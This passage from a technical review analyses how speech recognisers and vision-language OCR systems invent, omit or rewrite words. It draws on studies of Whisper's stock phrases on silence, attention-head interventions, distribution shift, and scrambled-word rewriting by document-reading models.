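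Rossenbach and colleagues examined the insertions by comparing the outputs with the references by hand. Some were harmless splits, such as "a weight" for "await", which counts as one substitution and one insertion. Others were loops. The most frequent kind on the YouTube recordings was a name added at the start of an utterance, as when "would involve" became "Matheus Aaron would involve". This name began 10 transcripts in the smaller training set and 74 in the larger one. The researchers listened to the 10 recordings and found that nobody said the name.

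These names resemble the speaker names that Whisper invented during its development, but here the CTC model produced them too. The only model that did not was a version of a more traditional design, trained with a fixed match between sounds and slices of audio. A CTC system can therefore invent fluent text if its training data repeatedly pair that text with recordings that do not contain it.

All the designs also left out long sections of some YouTube recordings. CTC models had the most extreme omissions, sometimes dropping almost an entire utterance. Weak acoustic evidence does not readily explain the omissions, because the affected recordings seemed no harder to understand than the rest. The encoder-decoder also failed on mostly different recordings than the CTC model and the transducer did.

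Faulty transcripts may also have contributed to the omissions. Rossenbach and colleagues picked out 30 training clips for which a CTC model had returned nothing. All 30 contained speech, but 27 had transcripts that did not match it, and the other three had Indonesian translations of the English. Training on such mismatches might lead a CTC model to omit speech by outputting blanks, and an autoregressive decoder to invent text by writing common phrases. Rossenbach and colleagues did not test this explanation.

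*LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with 25,000 hours of Loquacious and large language models as decoders. The trend towards insertions did not continue. On a test set combining all the types of speech, a recogniser with a half-billion-parameter decoder deleted 1.53% of words and inserted 1.59%. With a seven-billion-parameter decoder, it deleted 1.42% and inserted 1.08%. The larger language model made fewer errors of both kinds, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger prior necessarily leads to more invented text. These rates are not directly comparable with the YouTube results, because the combined set includes a lot of clear read speech.

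### A broken phrase and a fluent one

Dysarthria is a disorder of the speech muscles that makes sounds slurred or irregular. In *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Aboeitta, Sharshar and colleagues (2025) trained several recognisers on speakers with dysarthria and tested them on recordings from the TORGO collection. In one recording, the speaker said "The hotel owner shrugged".

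| Recogniser | Output | Average WER on TORGO |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT encoder with CTC | "otl omner shrugg" | 50% |
| Whisper | "the hotel man" | 38% |
| HuBERT encoder with BART, a language model | "The otel owner shrug" | 30% |
| Whisper's encoder with Vicuna, a large language model | "The hotel owner shrugged" | 21% |

The CTC output is garbled, but a reader can see that it is wrong and might guess the sentence from it. Whisper's output consists of ordinary words, but it replaces the owner with a man and omits the verb. Whisper still has the lower WER on this sentence. Measured against the four-word reference, "The hotel man" has one substitution and one deletion, a WER of 50%, while the CTC output has three substitutions and one deletion, a WER of 100%. Neither output has an insertion, so Whisper's invented "man" would not show up in a count of insertions.

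This is a single example chosen by the researchers, who do not split the overall error rates into the three types. HuBERT and Whisper also have different encoders, trained on different data. The two HuBERT systems are easier to compare because they share an encoder, and the one with the language model produced text closer to what the speaker said. But a language model in the decoder did not always improve the result, since WER rose to 55% when the same encoder was connected to GPT-2, an older language model.

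CTC models can also insert many words when the speech is unfamiliar. After training on another collection, made up of single words, the HuBERT CTC model had a WER of 186% on TORGO, compared with 110% for Whisper. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words in the reference, so the CTC model must have inserted at least 86 words for every 100 spoken. Aboeitta and colleagues give no examples of these outputs, which may have been fragments rather than fluent text.

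### Recognisers that mostly omit or substitute

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* examines CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper intended to produce verbatim transcripts with fewer hallucinations. The recordings are conversations in a quiet room, with five minutes of speech from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. CrisperWhisper has a generative decoder, but among its 1,341 errors on these clear recordings, it left words out roughly nine times as often as it added them.

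The researchers counted errors slightly differently from WER. If the recogniser wrote "some of us" for "summer's", they recorded one substitution, whereas WER would count one substitution and two insertions. They also excluded 69 passages that they could not understand. CrisperWhisper wrote something for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Under the theory, fabrication is most likely in these passages, but without a reliable reference transcript nobody can tell how much of the text was invented.

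Many of the substitutions were serious too. Nearly a third sounded little or nothing like the original, such as "several kids" for "disabled kids". About a quarter made sense in context and sounded similar but changed the meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The researchers may have missed some errors of this kind, because they made the reference transcript by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output and overlooked several mistakes in the early rounds. The study also covers only one recogniser, so it cannot show whether an older design would have inserted even less.

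Substitutions made up an even larger share of the errors in *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), which tested the transcription stage of an assistant for people with memory difficulties. The researchers used a commercial speech service but do not state its name or design. They added background noise to audiobook recordings, and at the highest noise level the speech had about three times the power of the noise.

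| Condition | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 5.36% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 5.70% |
| Loudest noise | 9.85% | 0.27% | 0.46% | 10.58% |

Substitutions made up about 92% of the additional errors in noise. Jawaid and colleagues argue that substitutions are worse than missing words, since the memory assistant would store a confident, wrong transcript and later use it as evidence. The counts support the claim that this recogniser kept producing text in noise, but they do not show whether the wrong words were invented phrases, similar-sounding mistakes or garble.

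The test also covers only part of the planned recordings, 1,249 without noise and 672 with the loudest noise, taken in consecutive blocks instead of at random. Even without noise, the service's error rate was high compared with the three recognisers that Dekel and colleagues built, which had word error rates of 1.4–1.7% on the same audiobook collection. Some of the service's substitutions may therefore be differences in spelling or formatting, but these would not explain why the number of substitutions rose with the noise.

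Most errors on whispered speech were omissions. Mansoor and colleagues tested live recognisers on 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. On the whispered version, a self-hosted copy of Whisper left out 10.4% of the words and added 0.3%. Qwen3-ASR, which uses a large language model as its decoder, left out 30.6% and added 0.4%. No system added more than 0.7%. In a separate test with several people talking in the background, word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, again mostly because of missing words.

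Some of these omissions came from the speech detector that Mansoor and colleagues had placed in front of Qwen3-ASR, not from the decoder. When they made the detector less strict, the share of words missing in a smaller whispering test fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI's streaming version of Whisper left out only 0.4% of the 107 speakers' words.

### Decoding settings, encoders and references

Decoding settings can change the type of error even when the trained model stays the same. Each extra token lowers a transcript's probability, so a search over complete transcripts tends to select short ones. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. When Schmitt and colleagues combined it with a search that kept 32 candidates, their recogniser hallucinated heavily on a few recordings and sometimes inserted more than 500 words in one utterance.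 Without length normalisation, the same recogniser tended to produce short transcripts and deleted more words.

Such settings can matter more than the choice of design. The transducer that Rossenbach and colleagues trained on 2,500 hours had a WER of 21.9% on a YouTube test set when it always took the most probable label. Beam search reduced this to 12.4%. In the table above, their CTC model used an external language model and the encoder-decoder did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder either.

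The encoder and its earlier training can also create differences that seem to come from the decoder. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), CTC models had a median character error rate of 12.0%, against 14.8% for encoder-decoders, 17.8% for models with language-model decoders and 28.4% for transducers. But the CTC models' developers list from 143 to more than 1,600 languages for them, while the other models' developers list at most 99. The only two models with the same pretrained encoder, one with CTC and one with a language-model decoder, had error rates of 28.5% and 27.8% before further training. These similar rates suggest that the encoder matters more for accuracy than the decoder, but models with similar total error rates can still make different kinds of error, as the IBM comparison showed.

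Some systems' insertion rates depended heavily on the choice of reference transcript. On the quiet English recordings of Mansoor and colleagues, Gemini's insertions fell from 3.7% to 1.6% when the reference included the repetitions and corrections that the speaker had added to the script, so more than half of its apparent insertions were words the speaker had said. For ElevenLabs, another commercial recogniser, the rate fell only from 8.1% to 5.7%, so the speaker's additions did not account for most of its extra words.

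Counting errors one word at a time also mixes long inventions with scattered small mistakes. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR (2024)* proposes counting runs of consecutive errors per hour, treating insertions and substitutions as fabrication and deletions as omission. But a run of substitutions can be misheard words rather than invented text, and only someone listening to the recording can tell which. Barański and colleagues had annotators listen to the recordings and found hallucinations from all seven recognisers, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the recordings.

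## Experiments with silence, noise and unfamiliar audio

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty and any word in the output is a fabrication, so researchers can count these errors without a reference transcript or annotators. Barański and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 this way on 301,317 audio files. Of these, 253,278 came from AudioSet, a collection of labelled YouTube clips, and 38,738 came from three smaller sound collections. The remaining 9,301 contained artificial noise or silence.

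Whisper returned text for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" accounted for 24.8% of these invented outputs and "thanks for watching" for 10.3%. The researchers also added silence and other sounds to 80 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and found that Whisper could fabricate text next to real speech too.

### Why the measured rates differ

Other researchers have reported much higher rates for the same model. In *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025), it produced text for 99.97% of the 8,732 clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noise recordings up to four seconds long. That figure counts any output at all. Two later studies used the same clips but first applied Whisper's own tests for silence: *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues,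 2026) and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026).

| Study | Output that counted | Share of UrbanSound8K clips |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any text | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Text that passed at least one of Whisper's two tests | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text that passed the no-speech test, the only one applied | 76.08% |

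By default, Whisper's program discards a segment only if the no-speech token has a probability above 0.6 and the decoder has low confidence in its text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala dropped the second condition, so they discarded more. The gap of 20 percentage points suggests that Whisper often gave the same clip both a high probability of no speech and a confident transcript, although differences in software may explain part of the gap.

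The measured rate also depends on whether punctuation is counted. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran large-v3 on 42 recordings of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room. The model produced output for all of them, but words for only 61.9%. The 40.3% that Barański and colleagues reported also comes from a different mix of sounds, since UrbanSound8K supplied only 3% of their files.

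Wang and colleagues also ran a CTC model from NVIDIA on the UrbanSound8K clips, and it returned text for 13.52% of them. This large difference supports the prediction that generative decoders fabricate more than other designs on the same input. But the two models were trained on different data, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the CTC output consisted of words or fragments.

Audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, can make similar errors. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such models, all from 2025 or earlier, by asking "What does the speaker say in the recording?" when there was no intelligible speech. Ten answered correctly less than 10% of the time, including GPT-4o-Audio (6.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.14%). The eleventh, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.93%. The question wrongly implies that someone is speaking, so the test measures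 susceptibility to a misleading question as well as unprompted invention. For one clip of white noise, the invented speech included "Thank you for watching!" and "and subscribe for more videos!"

### Stock phrases and their likely origin

Whisper's most common invented phrases resemble video captions in other languages too. Zolkepli's examples include the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". He combined four public lists into one list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice, large-v3 produced words almost every time, and 53.6% of its outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. On clips from the same source that did contain speech, about 18–22% of outputs matched. The comparison is partly circular, because the list includes phrases that Barański and colleagues had collected from large-v3,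 mostly on AudioSet clips.

Of the 39,476 entries on the list that Zolkepli considered for further use, 35,594 had appeared only once. One begins "this vehicle s got 72 00 miles on it". Text this specific may be real speech that the people labelling the sounds missed, so some apparent fabrications may be correct transcripts.

The dominance of "thank you" fits a decoder that falls back on its language prior, but other outputs depend on the sound. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report "dog, dog, dog, dog" for a barking dog and "the train is coming up" for a car horn. Barański and colleagues found applause markers and imitations of animal noises. The most common phrase also varies by dataset, and on UrbanSound8K Whisper wrote "so" for 55.2% of clips. These patterns suggest that both the prior and false pairings of sounds and captions in the training data contribute.

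Barański and colleagues compiled phrases that Whisper often invented into a "Bag of Hallucinations", whose curated version has 294 entries. Deleting matching text from Whisper's output lowered WER. A similar list that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, worked less well. It reduced the share of clips with text from 44.25% to 38.75% on other ESC-50 clips, and only from 76.08% to 75.41% on UrbanSound8K. Such a list can also delete real speech, because people do say "thank you". Zolkepli therefore recommends using one only on audio already known to contain no speech.

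### Changing the model's attention heads

Wang and colleagues searched Whisper's decoder for the source of the invented text. Each of its layers has 20 self-attention heads, which control how the tokens already written influence the next one. The researchers switched off one numbered head at a time and ran UrbanSound8K again. Eight heads contributed to the problem, and switching off head 1 cut the rate of invented text by more than 30%. They call the other twelve robust because the rate rose without them, but it started at 99.97% and could rise by only three clips.

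With heads 1, 6 and 11 all switched off, Whisper wrote text for 24.10% of the clips. The effects of switching off individual heads did not add up. With only heads 1 and 11 off, the rate was 70.03%, higher than with head 1 alone off.

The researchers then trained these three heads on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. After five passes through the data, the rate fell to 15.51%, and outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. WER on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, rose by only 0.07 percentage points on the clearer test set and 0.06 on the harder one. When they trained the whole decoder the same way, it produced almost no text for noise, but WER on speech reached 100%, the same as for an empty transcript.

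The cause is less localised than "three heads" suggests, because the training changed heads 1, 6 and 11 in each of the decoder's 32 layers, or 96 of its 640 heads. A head's number is only its position in the layer, and nothing in the design gives heads with the same number the same role in different layers.

Aparin and colleagues found that the encoder matters too. Simple classifiers could partly predict from its internal states which non-speech clips would lead to text. Given one clip that led to text and one that didn't, a classifier for large-v3 ranked them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers greatly reduced the invented text by shifting ten features in the encoder's last layer, without changing the decoder.

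The table compares these changes with one made by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, who removed the patterns of decoder activity most associated with invented text. The starting rates differ because the studies counted text differently.

| Change to Whisper large-v3 | UrbanSound8K clips with text | WER on clear LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
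| Three heads trained on non-speech | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Whole decoder trained on non-speech | 99.97% → 0.01% | 2.12% → 100% |
| Encoder features shifted | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
| Decoder patterns removed for every clip | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |
| Decoder patterns removed only for doubtful clips | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

LibriSpeech consists of clearly read English, so testing on it can miss added errors on other kinds of speech. Shifting the encoder features raised the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings from 9.29% to 42.87%. Part of this increase came from the tool used to shift the features, which had not been trained on Chinese.

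Zolkepli found a clearer case of a model inventing less text but omitting more speech. Mesolitica, a Malaysian company, had trained Whisper turbo, a version with a smaller decoder, on Malay speech and on audio without speech. The share of environmental sound clips for which the model invented words fell from 80.7% to 9.3%. But the new model recovered only 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68.0% for the original. It also returned nothing for 58.0% of clips in which speech was repeated. Zolkepli concludes that the model had become less likely to write anything, without learning to tell speech from silence.

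To test this explanation, he trained 33 pairs of models based on large-v3. He trained both models in each pair on silence, noise, music and ordinary speech, but only one also on synthetic voices speaking Whisper's stock phrases. In 31 pairs, the model trained on the phrases wrote words for fewer recordings without a voice, and in 32 it recovered more of the phrases when they were really spoken. The best model reduced invented words from 61.9% to 2.4% on room tone, and from 99.9% to 47.8% on real recordings without a voice. It also recovered more of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8% to 82.7%. But WER on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and accuracy across 58 languages worsened.

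The models still wrote words for 76–91% of the recordings without a voice when Zolkepli changed only their attention layers. Also changing the feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer, usually helped, but only if the training included the spoken phrases. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few attention heads are the main cause, but they do not refute the earlier result because the training method and data were different.

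### Unfamiliar speech

Fabrication can also increase when speech differs from what a recogniser learned on. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on samples of up to 1,000 clips from each of several collections. These included meetings, mock medical consultations, Supreme Court recordings and simulated air traffic control. To measure how unfamiliar a collection was, they compared a recogniser's internal activity on it with the activity on LibriSpeech:

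shift = (1/L) × Σ ‖average activity of a layer on LibriSpeech − its average activity on the new collection‖²

The sum runs over all L layers, so a larger value means that the new speech produces a more different pattern inside the model.

They also introduced a hallucination error rate (HER), the share of clips whose transcript contains a hallucination. GPT-4o mini judged each clip by comparing its transcript with the reference, without access to the audio. It was instructed to count serious changes of meaning as well as invented content, so a misheard word could count as a hallucination. On a set of 500 mostly very inaccurate transcripts, it agreed with a human 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time.

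The increase in HER correlated strongly with the shift (0.91). The increase in WER correlated almost as strongly, so the result mainly shows that recognisers make more errors of all kinds on unfamiliar speech. The shift also combines differences in accent, vocabulary, speaking style and recording quality, so the correlation cannot show whether HER rose because the audio was unclear or because it was unfamiliar.

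The table gives WER followed by HER for three recognisers. HuBERT is a CTC model, and Qwen2-Audio has a large language model as its decoder.

| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | HuBERT | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2% / 0.3% | 2.2% / 0.1% | 2.0% / 0.7% |
| Conversational speech from YouTube | 15.5% / 7.9% | 21.3% / 2.4% | 47.4% / 32.1% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% / 4.5% | 32.2% / 12.0% | 25.5% / 22.8% |
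| Supreme Court | 18.8% / 15.4% | 30.2% / 20.4% | 35.3% / 37.1% |
| Meetings | 23.4% / 10.1% | 44.4% / 29.5% | 35.7% / 14.9% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% / 17.6% | 50.0% / 11.0% | 44.8% / 35.7% |

Atwany and colleagues conclude that encoder-only models such as HuBERT hallucinate less relative to their total errors. But HuBERT had a higher absolute HER than Whisper on the medical, court and meeting recordings. Either CTC models fabricate more than the theory predicts, or the judge counted some garbled transcripts as hallucinations. The second explanation is plausible because the judge could not check whether the wrong words sounded like the right ones, but the published rates don't show which explanation is correct.

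HER also measures something different from WER. Whisper had nearly the same WER on medical consultations and court recordings, but its HER was more than three times as high on the court recordings. Longer clips have more chances to contain at least one hallucination, so clip length may explain part of this gap.

Larger versions of Whisper generally had lower HERs on speech. On meetings, the smallest version had an HER of 26.3%, compared with 10.1% for large-v3, though improvements levelled off among the larger models. This counts against the idea that more capable recognisers necessarily fabricate more. On recordings without speech, the larger model did not consistently do better. Aparin and colleagues found invented text for 67.09% of UrbanSound8K clips with Whisper small and 95.98% with large-v3. On FSD50K, another sound collection, the rates were 81.95% for small and 75.08% for large-v3.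 The models also differ in training, since OpenAI trained large-v3 largely on the output of large-v2. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for fewer non-speech clips than large-v2 did, so it did not simply reproduce all of large-v2's fabrications.

### Weak evidence and unfamiliar evidence

Atwany and colleagues also altered recordings directly. Adding quiet white noise raised both error rates by about 142% in Whisper and Seamless, a recogniser from Meta. Changing the pitch by up to two semitones or the speed by up to 10% raised them by about 242%. These changes leave the words easy for a person to understand, so the recognisers may have failed because the speech sounded unfamiliar, not because information was missing. Noise designed to fool recognisers had the largest effect, raising the HER of Whisper large-v3 to 49.8%.

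Mild noise raised the HER of a strong model, large-v3, only from 0.3% to 0.4% on LibriSpeech, but it raised the smallest Whisper model's from 1.7% to 7.1%. *MOSEL* (2024), which describes a large collection of European speech, reports that Whisper's invented text typically appears with background noise or music.

These results broadly support the prediction that fabrication rises as the evidence for speech weakens, but the increase is not steady. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of room-tone recordings, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. Near-silent room tone contains less sound that could be mistaken for speech, and an empty transcript fits it better than it fits music. The music result is less certain because some songs may have contained singing.

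### From test clips to conversations

A fabrication rate of nearly 100% on clips without speech can correspond to a much lower rate across a whole conversation. Suppose a program divides an hour of conversation into 120 windows of 30 seconds, and only two contain no speech. If Whisper invents text for those two and no others, it does so in 1.7% of all windows.

Zolkepli showed how much the choice of recordings matters by running Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections. He counted clips in which the model wrote the same token at least six times in a row, or wrote words although a speech detector had found no voice. Such clips made up 54.70% of the AudioSet sample, 2.94% of the meetings and 0.39% of the company earnings calls. The rate was only 0.41% for GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos, because its creators had cut the recordings into segments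 that contain speech.

This method misses most text that Whisper invents in place of real speech, so the low rates underestimate fabrication in conversation. The *HALAS* annotators listened to the audio and found hallucinations in nearly a quarter of large-v3's outputs for difficult earnings-call clips.

Silence next to speech also affects Whisper differently from silence alone. When Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone before and after short spoken phrases, large-v3 recovered 68.5% of them, compared with 69.8% without the room tone. The share of outputs more than twice as long as the phrase rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Longer pauses may be riskier, since Koenecke and colleagues found more fabrication in recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, when there was more time without speech. The rate of fabrication in actual use also depends on whether a voice-activity filter removes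 silent passages before transcription.

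## Experiments with altered and unreadable documents

Speech experiments cannot easily separate a source that carries little information from one that is clear but improbable, although the theory treats the two differently. A recording in an unfamiliar accent may be both. Document-reading systems allow a cleaner test because researchers can print an unexpected word sharply and see whether the system copies or corrects it. The text they typed serves as an exact reference transcript.

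Researchers can also blur or cover an ordinary word. A system that then outputs a plausible word is filling a gap, which is a different error from overriding the evidence by rewriting clear print. The language prior easily explains gap-filling, but it explains overriding only if it outweighs the image. Suppose the training text makes "problem" a million times more probable than the typo "prbolem". A sharp image of the typo should favor "prbolem" by a much larger factor, so a system that used all the information in the image would still copy the typo. If a system rewrites clear print, either some of that information never reaches the decoder, or the decoder has not learned to rely on it.

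### Scrambled words on a clean page

Lee and colleagues, at Amazon, built a test called FaithC4 from web text in English (500 pages), Chinese (500) and Korean (455). They changed about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways. Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Random substitution replaces every letter in a word with a random one ("xkpmewqi"), and visual substitution replaces letters with ones of similar shape ("stsndord"). Chinese has no spaces between words, so its pages had only the two kinds of substitution. The researchers gave the pages to 15 systems: eight general-purpose vision-language models (VLMs), five VLMs specialised in reading documents, and two traditional systems, Tesseract and docTR. They asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text, without mentioning typos.

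On English pages, the alterations raised the WER of the traditional systems by at most 0.72 percentage points. They raised it by 0.10 to 3.42 points for the specialised VLMs, and the increase reached 6.90 points for InternVL3.5-4B, a general-purpose VLM. To see how much of the increase came from rewriting, the researchers sorted the errors at scrambled words into four groups: outputs that restored the original word, those within two edits of the printed letters, those that shared at least half their characters with the printed word, and unrelated outputs.

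| System | Scrambled words with an error | Share of those errors that restored the original | Approximate share of all scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR (traditional) | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (general VLM) | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (general VLM) | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general VLM) | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
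| InternVL3.5-4B (general VLM) | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2 (specialised VLM) | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| olmOCR-2 (specialised VLM) | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |

The last column multiplies the two before it to give a share of all altered words. The 58.63% for olmOCR is a share only of its errors at altered words. Lee and colleagues describe such figures as shares of altered words, but their four groups add up to 100% without including words the system copied correctly. By these figures, olmOCR restored fewer than 3 in 100 scrambled words and copied about 95 exactly.

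The contrast between the families is still clear in English, where Tesseract's misreadings of scrambled words were usually close to the printed text and never restored the original word. The results in Chinese and Korean are less consistent. Lee and colleagues write that traditional systems were affected least in all three languages, yet in Chinese the alterations slightly improved the score of Qwen3-VL-4B while Tesseract's error rate rose. In Korean, random substitution degraded Tesseract's performance more than that of any of the 13 VLMs, and Tesseract already had a WER of 40% on unaltered pages.

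Typed alterations are artificial, but VLMs also correct genuine spelling mistakes, though inconsistently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Uruguayan archives, reports that one model corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged.

### Errors on words nobody altered

Altering a few words also seemed to make models misread more of the unaltered words on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean English pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with scrambled words. This 7.3-fold rise was the largest among the general-purpose models. For olmOCR, the published rates are 0.42% and 3.76%, about a ninefold rise. The rates for Gemini-3-Flash and docTR rose about 1.2-fold. Models that rewrote more also tended to make more of these errors, and Lee and colleagues suspect a common mechanism.

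An English page has about 600 words, of which about 44 were scrambled. At the published error rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would make about 16 errors per page on the untouched words and fewer than two on the scrambled ones.

A second experiment casts some doubt on these figures. When the researchers highlighted a single scrambled word and asked the same model to read only that word, it made an error 31% of the time, compared with 4% for unaltered words. If it failed that often when transcribing whole pages, the scrambled words alone would add more than two points to WER, most of the 3.3-point rise the researchers measured. Reading one highlighted word may be harder than transcribing a page. But the program that matched errors to words may also have assigned some of the errors on scrambled words to neighbouring words, in which case the true rewriting rate is higher than the table suggests and the spillover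 is smaller.

### Where one model rewrites

Lee and colleagues used the highlighted words to try to locate where rewriting happens inside Qwen3-VL-4B. The model has 36 layers, and each one transforms the internal representation it receives from the layer before, which is a long list of numbers. They compared the representations for the original and altered versions of the same word, just before the model began its answer, using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction.

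Up to layer 12, the similarity stayed above 0.999 for every kind of alteration. By the last layer it had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random letters. The model restored the original in 4.9% of scrambled cases, 6.0% of visual ones and none of the random ones, which had no recognisable word to restore.

The pattern was sharper among the 409 scrambled words. The researchers divided them into quarters by similarity in the last layer, and 19 of the 20 rewrites fell in the quarter where the representation had changed least, or nearly one in five words in that quarter. Eighteen of the 20 were words of four to six letters, and the model restored none of the 138 words with eight or more.

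In some early and late layers, the model gave the altered words more attention than the originals, up to 2.14 times as much for scrambled words. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting depends on how far the alteration shifts the model's internal representation, not on how much attention the model gives the word.

The correlation is convincing, but it may not identify a cause. The model settles on its first output token in the last layer. If it is about to write "problem" for both the original and the scramble, its two representations will be similar there because the output is the same. A better test would measure similarity in a middle layer, or push the representation away from the original and check whether the model then copied the typo. The study also probed only one model, and 20 rewrites are few for a precise cutoff by word length.

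### Less image, more guessing

DeepSeek-OCR is a VLM that compresses a page into a small number of image tokens. The user can choose how many, which varies the strength of the visual evidence without changing the print. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) printed the text of 112 English pages in its original form, then with various alterations, and finally with every word replaced by random letters. The table gives precision, roughly the share of the output that matches the page.

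| System | Original text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 (traditional) | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, fewest image tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, more image tokens | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, most image tokens in this test | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |

The fewer image tokens DeepSeek-OCR had, the more its performance fell when the text stopped making sense. Milder alterations showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "published" with "breadboxed", precision fell by 11.2 points with the fewest tokens and by 0.6 with the most. This is what Bayes' rule predicts when the prior stays the same and the evidence weakens. It suggests that a VLM might override print that looks perfectly clear to a person because the compressed version that the decoder receives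 may not be legible.

Precision can fall because of garbled output as well as fluent invention. DeepSeek-OCR rewrote "ayreadl", which is "already" with two letters swapped, as "already". But it transcribed the random string "EYuoV" as "E'vuol", an error any reader would notice. The contrast with traditional OCR also rests on only one working system. Liang and colleagues classed another system, MinerU, as a traditional pipeline, but it treated the whole page as a single block and scored under 10% even on ordinary text.

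Strengthening a model's language skills has a similar effect to degrading the image. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a small VLM whose developers used a text-only model to restore language skills it had lost in training. The treated model failed on 11 of 50 images of non-words, including one where it read "PEAEC" as "peace", while the untreated version failed on 4.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic books

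VLMs have had the most training on web text and English. Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar comparison on material VLMs have been trained on much less, using 90 pages from printed editions of Ancient Greek and about 3,200 lines from Arabic books. They tested five VLMs and two traditional systems, Tesseract and Kraken. The first two columns of figures give the median character error rate on real scans. The other two give the median rise, in percentage points, when the researchers typeset similar texts with the letters thoroughly shuffled.

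| System | Greek scans | Arabic scans | Rise, shuffled Greek | Rise, shuffled Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken (traditional) | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 7.5% | 24.6% | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | 16.85 | 10.55 |
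| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | 42.45 | 26.24 |

The two families overlap in accuracy on real scans. Kraken, whose developers had trained it on the same kinds of books, was the best or joint best in both languages, while Tesseract was worse than most of the VLMs. Shuffling letters raised error rates by at least 10.55 points for every VLM and by at most 6.05 points for the traditional systems. Changing the order of words while leaving each word intact changed error rates by at most 1.65 points in either family, so the relevant prior seems to concern which letters make a word much more than which words make a sentence. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the VLMs may be poor at reading unfamiliar strings, which would raise their error rates even if they were not altering the strings to resemble real words.

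The types of error on real scans also differed. When a VLM misread the letters of an Arabic word, it produced another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. The gap was narrower in Greek, at 27.2% for VLMs, 17.1% for Kraken and 21.2% for Tesseract. VLM errors were also spread across more lines. LightOnOCR and Kraken had the same median error rate on Greek pages, but Kraken got 53.4% of the lines exactly right and LightOnOCR only 27.3%.

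Extra words are a less reliable sign of a generative system. Based on the published error counts, the VLMs added between about 59 and 242 unsupported words per 1,000 in Arabic, compared with 10 for Kraken and 58 for Tesseract. In Greek, four of the five VLMs added between 3 and 8, about the same as Kraken, while the fifth, olmOCR, added 56 and Tesseract added 41.

### Did the model look at the page?

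A wrong word that happens to be a real word could come from the prior or from a misreading. To tell these apart, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much each token in a transcript depended on the image:

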